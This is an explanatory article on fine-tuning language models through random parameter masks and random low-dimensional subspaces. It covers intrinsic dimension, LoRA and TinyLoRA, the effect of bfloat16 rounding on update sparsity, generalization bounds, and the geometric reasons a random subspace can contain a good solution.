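# Random parameter masks and random subspaces that fine-tune as well as selected ones

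## Training only part of a pretrained network

A neural network is a series of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers in those matrices are its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on far fewer examples, chosen for a purpose such as summarising documents or solving mathematics problems. *Full fine-tuning* can change every parameter, so for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, it produces 175 billion new numbers to store for each task.

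Training a small part of a pretrained network often works about as well as training all of it, and that part can often be chosen at random. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained only a random 0.1% of a model's parameters and matched full fine-tuning on a collection of language tasks.

### What one training step does

Training lowers a *loss*, a number measuring how badly the model does on the current examples. The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes when that parameter alone moves a little. A gradient of 2 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, multiplies each parameter's gradient by a constant called the *learning rate*, $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the parameter.

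Language-model training now almost always uses Adam or its close variant AdamW instead. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and take the step

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the gradients by ten makes the top and bottom of the fraction ten times larger, so the step stays the same. Suppose two parameters have gradients of 5 and 0.0005, and the learning rate is 0.0001. Gradient descent moves the first by 0.0005 and the second by 0.00000005, while Adam's first step moves both by 0.0001.

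This gives the rule of thumb that Adam moves every trainable parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, though it is safer to treat that as a usual maximum. A parameter whose gradient keeps its sign gets a full step. If the sign flips from batch to batch, $m$ shrinks towards zero while $v$ does not, so the step shrinks too. In measurements on robot-control models, reported in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), most AdamW steps were far below the learning rate. Steps larger than the learning rate are possible but need unusual gradients. Kingma and Ba gave an upper bound of about 3.2 times the learning rate at their default settings, but this is too low. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) constructed a gradient history that gives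 a step of 6.57 times the learning rate, though it needs 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a sudden run of large ones.

Adam takes no bigger steps for a small set of parameters than for a large one, so at the same learning rate the small set changes the model's behaviour less. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained only the last $k$ blocks (the repeated layers of a language model) in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/k$. They explain this with a first-order estimate in which each block contributes about the same amount to the drop in loss, so $k$ blocks give $k$ times the drop at a given rate. By this rule, the best rate for training one block out of 32 is about 32 times the best rate for training them all. Xu and Zhang saw the same tendency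 with parameters scattered at random. With 0.001% of the model trainable, the best rate could be as high as 0.1, at which other methods diverged. A test that uses the same learning rate for the small set and the full model will therefore tend to make the small set look worse than it is.

### Masks, random subspaces and LoRA on one small matrix

Every method here starts from the same equation, new weights = pretrained weights + change:

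$$W = W_0 + \Delta$$

Full fine-tuning allows any $\Delta$. The other methods differ in which $\Delta$ they allow. Take a matrix of nine weights, with invented numbers:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.20&0.10\\0.30&0.40&-0.60\\-0.10&0.20&0.70\end{pmatrix}$$

A *mask* is a fixed yes/no choice for each parameter that says whether it may change. Suppose the mask allows only the second weight in the first row and the first weight in the third row. Training might then end with

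$$\Delta_{\text{mask}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.03&0\\0&0&0\\-0.02&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Seven of this matrix's nine weights keep their pretrained values, so the *trainable fraction* $p$ is two ninths of the matrix. Any such fraction depends on what it is measured against. Xu and Zhang placed trainable parameters only in the query and value matrices of each attention layer but counted them as a share of the whole model. They used a *random mask*. Before training, a biased coin flip decides whether each parameter is trainable, regardless of the task, and that choice stays fixed throughout training. With a *selected mask*, the trainable parameters are instead those that score highest on some measure, such as gradient size.

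A *random subspace* restricts the change differently. Draw two matrices of random signs, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and leave them alone from then on. The only trainable numbers are two multipliers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. If training ends at $z_1=0.02$ and $z_2=-0.01$, the change is

$$0.02\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}-0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&-0.03&0.03\\-0.03&0.03&0.01\\0.01&0.01&-0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

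All nine weights changed, but training adjusted only two numbers. Changing either number moves the weights together in fixed proportions. A mask is a special case, a subspace in which each direction changes a single weight. A task's *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of random directions that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the method practitioners use most. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta = BA$, and train both. With a rank of one, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row:

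$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&-0.01&0.03\\0.04&-0.02&0.06\\-0.02&0.01&-0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Training six numbers instead of nine weights is a small reduction, but the reduction grows with the size of the matrix. One of GPT-3's square matrices of width 12,288 holds about 151 million weights, and a rank-one change to it takes 24,576 numbers. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so the change is zero when training begins. Hu and colleagues took the idea from the work on intrinsic dimension, but LoRA's final directions are learned rather than random, because training adjusts $A$ and $B$, whereas $P_1$ and $P_2$ stay fixed. On RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, LoRA trained 0.3 million numbers and averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a standard set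 of language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning averaged 86.4, a figure that Hu and colleagues took from earlier work.

A masked update changes few weights but can have high rank (the example above has rank two), while a LoRA update changes nearly every weight in the matrix and has low rank by construction.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Any of these restrictions can go with either of the two training procedures that matter most here. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the training data pairs prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers of its own to each prompt, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number or running unit tests on code. Training then makes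 the answers that pass more likely and those that fail less likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two losses side by side. With $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

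The answers on the left come from a fixed outside source, $\pi_\beta$, while those on the right come from the model itself and are each weighted by their *advantage*, $A$. GRPO, the most common algorithm in RLVR, computes the advantage within a group of answers to one prompt, as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the prompt gives no signal.

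In RLVR, the model trains on its own output, so a bad step also spoils the data for the next one. Practitioners therefore keep learning rates low. Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003 and found that training became unstable above about 0.000005.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" for three different experiments.

The first is to train under a mask fixed in advance, as Xu and Zhang did. Only the chosen parameters change, and they have the whole run to compensate for the frozen ones. If the result is about as good as full fine-tuning, the chosen set has *training sufficiency*.

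The second experiment begins with an ordinary full fine-tuning run. Afterwards one copies the final values of a few parameters into the pretrained model and leaves everything else as it was before. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this grafting and write it as

$$\bar\theta = \gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

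Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters, $\gamma$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the small matrix, suppose full fine-tuning had changed all nine weights, including the two that the mask selects, which changed by 0.02 and −0.01. Copying transfers exactly those two changes. Training under the mask gave 0.03 and −0.02 instead, because those two weights had to make up for the seven that could not change. Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a good $\gamma$ by optimisation. With 4,096 training examples, they found sets of at most 0.01% of RoBERTa-base's parameters, fewer than 8,500 numbers, that kept at least about 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. A set that passes this test has *copying sufficiency*. They consider it essential that no training happens after the copy, since retraining could produce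 the skill by a different mechanism from the one in the original run.

The third experiment places no restriction on training and counts how many weights differ before and after an ordinary run. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for publicly released models and found that 68.5% to 96% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Unlike LoRA's low-rank updates, the changes had a rank above 99% of the maximum.

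Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Training software commonly stores or uses weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. They found that about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same 16-bit value from one step to the next. If the software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, the small steps add up there and eventually change the 16-bit values. Without that copy, they are lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* reports that rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at a learning rate of 0.0001. If every step were as large as the learning rate, rounding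 would be guaranteed to erase only 12%, which is evidence that most AdamW steps are much smaller. With a 32-bit copy, at most 0.2% of the weights in one of the models stayed unchanged in a step. Rounding also alters the learning-rate rule of Chen and colleagues. Without the 32-bit copy, the best rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the best rate for training one block out of 32 is about 6 times higher, not 32 times.

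*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Mukherjee and colleagues' count of unchanged weights with a more accurate test. The earlier count treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which miscounts because the spacing of 16-bit numbers depends on their size. The new count found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, but they do not think rounding explains all of it. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, visibly changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer's query matrix, the positions that two runs both changed made up 58% of the positions that either changed, against 43% expected by chance. The starting model therefore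 has some influence on where changes become visible, but the margin over chance is modest, and a weight that looks untouched may have had a gradient at every step.

If many sets of parameters with little in common are each enough for a skill, then being enough does not by itself show that the skill is located in any one of them. Panigrahi and colleagues set out to find where the skills from fine-tuning "reside", and found a tiny set of parameters that is enough. Xu and Zhang, however, chose their set at random. A second random set would share few positions with the first, and there is no obvious reason why it should do worse.

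## Intrinsic dimension and the number of random directions that suffice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to measure how many random directions a task needs. They used it on networks trained from scratch, and others later applied it to fine-tuning. Every version writes the network's parameters as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

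Here $\theta_0$ holds the $D$ starting parameters, and $P$ is a matrix of random numbers with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Each column is one direction, scaled to length one. As in the nine-weight example, $P$ stays fixed and training adjusts only the multipliers in $z$, which start at zero. At each step the software computes the gradient for all $D$ parameters as usual and then multiplies it by $P^\top$, which leaves one slope per direction. The measurement goes like this:

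1. Train all $D$ parameters normally and note the score.
2. Draw $P$ with a small $d$ and train $z$ alone.
3. Raise $d$ and repeat until the score reaches 90% of the one from step 1.

The value of $d$ at that point is the intrinsic dimension, d90.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a problem they could solve by hand. The loss on a list of 1,000 numbers is zero when the first hundred sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at $d=10$. A network with 199,210 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, had a d90 of about 750, or 0.4% of its parameter count. Across twenty networks of the same type, the parameter count varied by a factor of 24 and d90 by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly all the extra parameters were redundant for this task. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network had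 to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, d90 rose to 190,000. They drew three random projections at each size, and the choice of projection made little difference to the score.

They chose 90% because the dimension needed to match the full score exactly was unstable. It could approach $D$ when the fully trained network was very well tuned, and it could drop sharply when the restriction happened to reduce overfitting. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) later defined intrinsic dimension strictly as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under this definition, any bounded solution set has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full parameter count, however simple the set is. For practical use, they suggest looser versions that accept a high probability instead of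 certainty, or that count near-solutions as solutions. A 90% threshold counts near-solutions, so d90 depends on the tolerance chosen.

### Random directions in language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. For them $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model. Their first obstacle was $P$ itself. For RoBERTa-Large and $d=1{,}000$, it would take up 1.42 terabytes. They replaced it with the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for their larger networks:

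$$M = HG\Pi HB$$

The factors apply from right to left. $B$ flips the sign of each entry at random, and $H$, a Hadamard matrix, replaces each entry with a signed sum of all the entries. $\Pi$ shuffles the results, $G$ multiplies each by a random number from a normal distribution, and $H$ mixes them again. The product behaves much like a dense random matrix, but the software stores only the signs, the shuffle and the random multipliers, so storage grows with $D$ instead of $D\times d$. For a network of 60 million parameters with $d$ at 1% of that, Li and colleagues timed one pass through the transform at 0.8 seconds and estimated about 4,400 seconds for a dense matrix.

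Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a layer-aware version, which multiplies the random change in each layer $i$ by a trainable number $\lambda_i$:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(Pz)_i$$

Training can then make large changes in some layers and small ones in others. The $\lambda$s count toward $d$, so a model with 24 layers has $d-24$ numbers left for $z$.

They measured d90 on two GLUE tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP is the same task for questions, with about 363,000 pairs. For each model and task, they ran 100 subspace trainings with $d$ between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates for each.

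| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so 1,861 is roughly 0.002% of them.

Pretraining lowers d90. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell throughout, although the pretraining data did not include the six tasks. At every checkpoint, d90 was lower for easier tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, than for ANLI, a set of inference questions written to make models answer incorrectly.

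They also found that larger models tend to have lower d90, but the evidence for this is weaker. Training many sizes of one model would have cost too much, so they compared existing models from eight families, which differ in pretraining as well as size. BERT-Large was also an exception on MRPC, where it needed more directions than BERT-base with the plain method.

### What a 90% threshold leaves out

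A model can reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score with much less than 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) got 84.46% on MRPC by fully fine-tuning BERT-base, and 69.66% by freezing all twelve encoder layers and training only the word embeddings and the final classifier. Reaching 90% of the full score takes 76.0%, which is less than halfway from the frozen-encoder score to the full score. On QQP, the frozen encoder scored 84.48%, already more than 90% of the full score of 91.07%. The subspaces of Aghajanyan and colleagues also included the classifier, so some of the 9,295 directions that BERT-base needed on QQP may have been used to train the classifier rather than to change the language model.

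Reaching the rest of the score can take many more random directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Li and colleagues trained a 280,000-parameter ResNet, a type of image network. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 random directions to reach 90% of the score of LeNet, a weaker network, and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own score from full training. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, a network of 1.25 million parameters reached 34.3% accuracy with 500,000 directions, compared with 55.5% for full training.

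d90 doesn't identify a location in the network, because each random direction, including each of the 1,861 for BERT-base, changes weights throughout the model. A fresh draw of $P$ gives different directions that should do about as well. The layer-aware version comes closest to identifying a location, since its $\lambda$s show which layers changed most, but the change inside each layer is still random.

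### Directions taken from a fine-tuning run

A task needs far fewer directions when someone chooses them well. Zhang and colleagues first ran full fine-tuning and saved the model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For each encoder layer they stacked the saved versions into a matrix and extracted the main directions along which the layer had moved. They then went back to the pretrained model and retrained it along those directions only, 32 per layer, or 64 for MNLI, the largest task. Training was unstable at first, so they averaged 16 separately initialised copies of each layer's 32 numbers. The optimiser therefore adjusts 16 times as many numbers, but the layer still moves in only 32 directions. They trained the embeddings and the classifier in full in every condition. These are the average scores on eight GLUE tasks:

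| Model | Encoder frozen | Random directions | Directions from the run | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.81 | 72.54 | 81.21 | 82.13 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.04 | 71.13 | 84.40 | 85.43 |

With BERT-base, random directions closed 22% of the gap between the frozen encoder and full fine-tuning, while directions from the fine-tuning run closed 93%. On MRPC, 384 directions from the run (32 in each of twelve layers) gave 84.31%, almost the same score as full fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues needed 1,861 random directions, about five times as many, to reach a much easier target, though their subspace also had to cover the embeddings and the classifier.

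Choosing the directions reduces the number needed, but this is less impressive than it looks, because finding them takes a complete fine-tuning run. The resulting subspace contains that run's solution, or comes very close to it, by construction. In the extreme case one direction is enough, because the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones contains the solution. The size of a chosen subspace is therefore a poor measure of a task's difficulty. The size of a random subspace is a better measure, because the subspace is picked without knowledge of the solution.

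Some of the chosen directions carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues built an eight-direction subspace from all eight GLUE tasks, then tested BERT-base on each task with that task's direction removed. The seven remaining directions averaged 76.47, compared with 70.82 for eight random ones.

Directions can also come from the pretrained weights, so no first run is needed. *PMSS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds them from selected rows and columns of each weight matrix and trains only a small matrix between them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, this method beat LoRA by 12.89 points with LLaMA2-7B and by 3.11 points with Gemma-7B, while training fewer parameters.

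### Thirteen trainable numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller with a method they call TinyLoRA. To each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ it adds the change

$$\Delta = U\Sigma R V^\top,\qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W_0$, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. TinyLoRA keeps only the largest $r$ pieces. The main experiments use $r=2$, so each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix, and only the $v_i$ are trained. Several weight matrices can share the same $v$, which further reduces the number of trainable parameters.

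TinyLoRA's directions are only partly random. The change to each matrix stays inside the space set by its two largest singular components, where four numbers describe every possible change. The random $P_i$ only determine which combinations of those four numbers training can reach. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, 196 in all, so a run with 196 trainable numbers has one per matrix, which sets the size and sign of a fixed random pattern. With 13 trainable numbers, about 15 matrices share each one. TinyLoRA is therefore a poor test of whether purely random directions are enough, and its parameter counts are not comparable with the d90 values above.

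Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO on hard mathematics problems and tried several learning rates for each count of trained numbers. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion. Training 13 numbers thus gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The shares were smaller for other models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, 196 numbers gave only 29% of the gain and 100,352 gave 80%. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 16 numbers gave 29%. The untrained and fully fine-tuned scores come from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in testing could shift all these shares.

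The significance of the best-known result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, depends heavily on the untrained model's accuracy. The paper's text gives 76% for the untrained 7B model, but its results table gives 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3B one. If the 7B model started at 76%, the 13 numbers added 15 points, but if it started at 88.2%, even full fine-tuning, which reached 91.7%, added only about 3.5.

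Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at these sizes: 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, against 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training tries to reproduce every detail of a worked answer, and most of that detail is irrelevant to getting the problem right. By contrast, marking four answers right or wrong gives at most four bits of information. They also suspect that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They note that the method works only with reinforcement learning on large models and that they tested it only on mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same result, and barely improved with fewer than five.

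Training so few numbers does not require gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned one to eight TinyLoRA numbers by Bayesian optimisation. Their program tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, fits a statistical model to all the counts so far and uses it to pick the next setting. They limited the search to the distance Adam could travel in the same number of steps, roughly the learning rate times the step count. Over 2,098 training runs on ten models, this matched or beat GRPO when tuning four or fewer numbers, using about 30% of GRPO's training computation. The advantage came mostly from Qwen models. On the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, the two methods were usually within a point of each other. A count of correct answers is therefore enough to set a few numbers, which fits Morris and colleagues' explanation. This does not mean that tuning four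 numbers comes close to full fine-tuning, because GRPO also tuned only those few numbers.

### Guarantees for new examples

If a task needs only $d$ numbers, a model has less room to memorise its training examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues turned this into a bound on the error on new examples, given $m$ training examples:

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

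The bound does not depend on the size of the model. For MRPC, the square root in the bound is about 0.71 with BERT-base's 1,861 directions and 0.24 with RoBERTa-Large's 207, but the $O$ leaves a constant unspecified, so neither figure is a guarantee. The bound also covers only models trained inside the subspace, not full fine-tuning.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds with real numbers in them. Suppose the training set has $m$ problems, the model answers each one $n$ times, and the change to the model compresses to $C$ bits. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

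$$\text{accuracy on new problems} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac1n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Their mathematics set has 456,285 problems. With $n=64$ and $\delta=0.05$, a change that takes 5,000 bits to store lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A LoRA update of 3 million numbers, stored at 2.3 bits each, would lower it by more than 250 points. The guarantee would then be below zero and therefore worthless, so they needed TinyLoRA.

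They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA, trained a TinyLoRA student of Qwen3.5-4B to imitate it, and then rounded the student's trained parameters to five levels. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, so such small updates can work outside mathematics. The guaranteed accuracy was 6% to 11% below the students' measured accuracy and 9% to 51% above that of the untrained model. The guarantee holds only for new problems drawn from the same source as the training set.

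In the mathematics runs, students that imitated a teacher earned about 10% more reward than TinyLoRA models trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The same small subspace therefore contained better solutions than reinforcement learning had found by then. Similarly, a measured dimension such as d90 is the size at which one training method succeeded, and a better method might succeed with fewer directions.

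## Why a random subspace or a random mask can contain a good solution

If 1,861 random directions are enough to fine-tune BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, then good solutions must be very common in its parameter space. A simple test problem from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen, and how a random mask can fail where a random subspace succeeds. The problem has ten blocks of 100 parameters, and the first block must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10.

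### Ten conditions on a thousand parameters

The ten sums are ten equations in 1,000 unknowns, so the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional sheet. Raising one parameter of any solution by 0.3 and lowering another in the same block by 0.3 gives another solution.

Training in a random subspace replaces the 1,000 unknowns with $d$ multipliers, one for each random direction. Each direction changes all ten sums by different random amounts, so the problem becomes ten equations in $d$ unknowns. With probability one, nine multipliers give no solution, ten give exactly one, and each further direction adds a dimension of solutions. Bigger blocks would add unknowns to the original problem but no equations, so ten directions would still be enough.

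With a mask, each trainable parameter appears in only one of the ten equations, so the mask works if and only if it includes at least one parameter from every block. The figures for masks here come from counting combinations, not from Li and colleagues. Of all possible sets of ten parameters, only about 0.04% ($100^{10}$ sets) include one from each block, so a random mask of ten parameters almost always fails. The chance of success is about 22% with 20 random parameters, 64% with 30, and 99% with 66.

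Many different masks work, and they need not overlap. One can divide the 1,000 parameters into 100 separate sets of ten, each containing one parameter from every block, and train any of these sets to a perfect solution. But a mask that leaves out a whole block fails, even if it contains all 900 other parameters.

Li and colleagues orient their subspaces at random for a related reason. If the subspace and the solution set both line up with the axes, they may intersect more or less often than chance would suggest. Masks always line up with the axes, so results about random subspaces don't automatically apply to them.

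A mask also makes the parameters move farther. Suppose the sum of a block's 100 parameters is 1 below its target. Gradient descent on all of them raises each by 0.01, a Euclidean distance of 0.1. If only one parameter can change, it has to move by 1, ten times as far.

### Low-loss regions seen from the starting point

The good solutions in a real network do not form a flat sheet. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) extends the dimension-counting argument to this case. It defines $S$ as the set of all parameter settings with a loss of at most $\epsilon$, and analyzes how likely a random $d$-dimensional subspace through the starting point is to intersect $S$.

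What matters is how large $S$ looks from the starting point. They draw a sphere around that point and project $S$ onto it, just as the moon covers a patch of the sky. A random line of sight is more likely to hit the moon if the moon is closer, and a random subspace is more likely to hit $S$ if the start is closer to $S$. The size of the patch is its *Gaussian width*:

$$w = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_g\left[\sup_{x,y}\,\langle g,\,x-y\rangle\right]$$

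The width $w$ of the patch $S$ is an average over many random vectors $g$ drawn from a normal distribution. For each $g$, we find the greatest distance along $g$ between two points of the patch and multiply half of that distance by the length of $g$. The square of the width behaves like a dimension. If the patch is the part of the sphere that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, $w^2$ is about $k$, so Larsen and colleagues call $w^2$ the *local angular dimension* of $S$.

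Gordon's escape theorem, a 1988 result in geometry, then gives the chance of a miss. With $D$ parameters in total and $k=D-d$ larger than $w^2$,

$$P(\text{miss})\ \ge\ 1-3.5\,\exp\left[-\frac{\left(k/\sqrt{k+1}-w\right)^2}{18}\right]$$

The miss becomes nearly certain once $k$ is well above $w^2$, so the smallest subspace that can succeed has about

$$d^* = D - w^2$$

directions. In the ten-block problem the local angular dimension is about 990, which gives a threshold of about 10. For BERT-base, the same formula implies that the region of acceptable solutions has an angular dimension within about two thousand of the full 110 million. Seen from the pretrained weights, it is open in almost every direction.

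The theorem shows that a random subspace below the threshold misses $S$, whatever the shape of $S$. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the subspace hits the convex hull of the patch, meaning the patch with its gaps and dents filled in. Nobody has shown that the low-loss regions of neural networks are convex, so the theorem explains why too few directions fail, but the evidence that enough directions succeed comes from experiments.

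Larsen and colleagues ran those experiments on three small image networks, with up to 272,500 parameters, trained on five image datasets. For the smallest network, they repeated the training ten times at each subspace size. The chance of reaching a given accuracy rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 as $d$ increased, and higher accuracy needed more directions. To start closer to the solution, they also trained the whole network for 4, 8 or 16 steps, then drew a random subspace through the point it had reached. After more of these initial steps, fewer random directions were enough to reach high target accuracies. This may also explain why Aghajanyan and colleagues found that d90 falls as RoBERTa is pretrained, although pretraining uses different data from the task, while the initial steps here used the same data.

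Larsen and colleagues also compared random subspaces with two methods that use information from training. Subspaces built from the main directions of a full training run reached full accuracy with only 20 to 60 dimensions, but finding those directions takes a full run first, as it does for Zhang and colleagues' directions for language models. For the second method, the lottery ticket, they trained the network for two epochs, permanently set the smallest weights to zero, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. Over the range of sizes where they could compare the two, lottery tickets did no better than random subspaces, except with one network on CIFAR-10. When very few weights remained, the tickets often failed because an entire layer had gone, much as a mask fails in the ten-block problem when it misses a block. With small networks, however, Araya and colleagues found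 that pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed, once the remaining weights had been fine-tuned.

### Curvature and the direction of the solution

The Gaussian width is hard to compute for a real network, so both Larsen and colleagues and later researchers approximate the loss around a good solution by a bowl. The bowl has a curvature $\lambda_i$ along each of $D$ perpendicular directions. If the start is at distance $R$ from the bottom and the loss may exceed its minimum by $\epsilon$, the estimated threshold is

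$$d^* \approx \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2+2\epsilon}$$

Each term is between 0 and 1. A steep direction, where an error of size $R$ would raise the loss by far more than $\epsilon$, adds almost 1 to the total, and a flat direction adds almost nothing, so the threshold is roughly the number of steep directions. The ten-block problem has ten steep directions, one per sum, and 990 completely flat ones, so the formula gives just under 10.

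Random subspaces are of little use when the loss is equally steep in every direction. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) consider the case where the good solutions form a ball. If the ball's radius is half the distance from the start to its centre, a random subspace needs about 75% as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Fine-tuning in a few thousand directions therefore depends on the loss being flat in most directions. Cheng and colleagues cite several studies that found a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones in deep networks.

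Their main improvement is to account for where the solution lies as well as how far away it is. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance the model has to travel along direction $i$. For each subspace size $d$, they find the number $\kappa$ that satisfies the first equation below, and then use the second to estimate how much error the best point in the subspace leaves:

$$d=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\qquad\qquad \text{remaining error}=\sum_i\frac{\kappa\,\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\,\Delta_i^2$$

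The predicted threshold is the smallest $d$ that brings the remaining error down to $2\epsilon$. As $d$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks, and so does the error.

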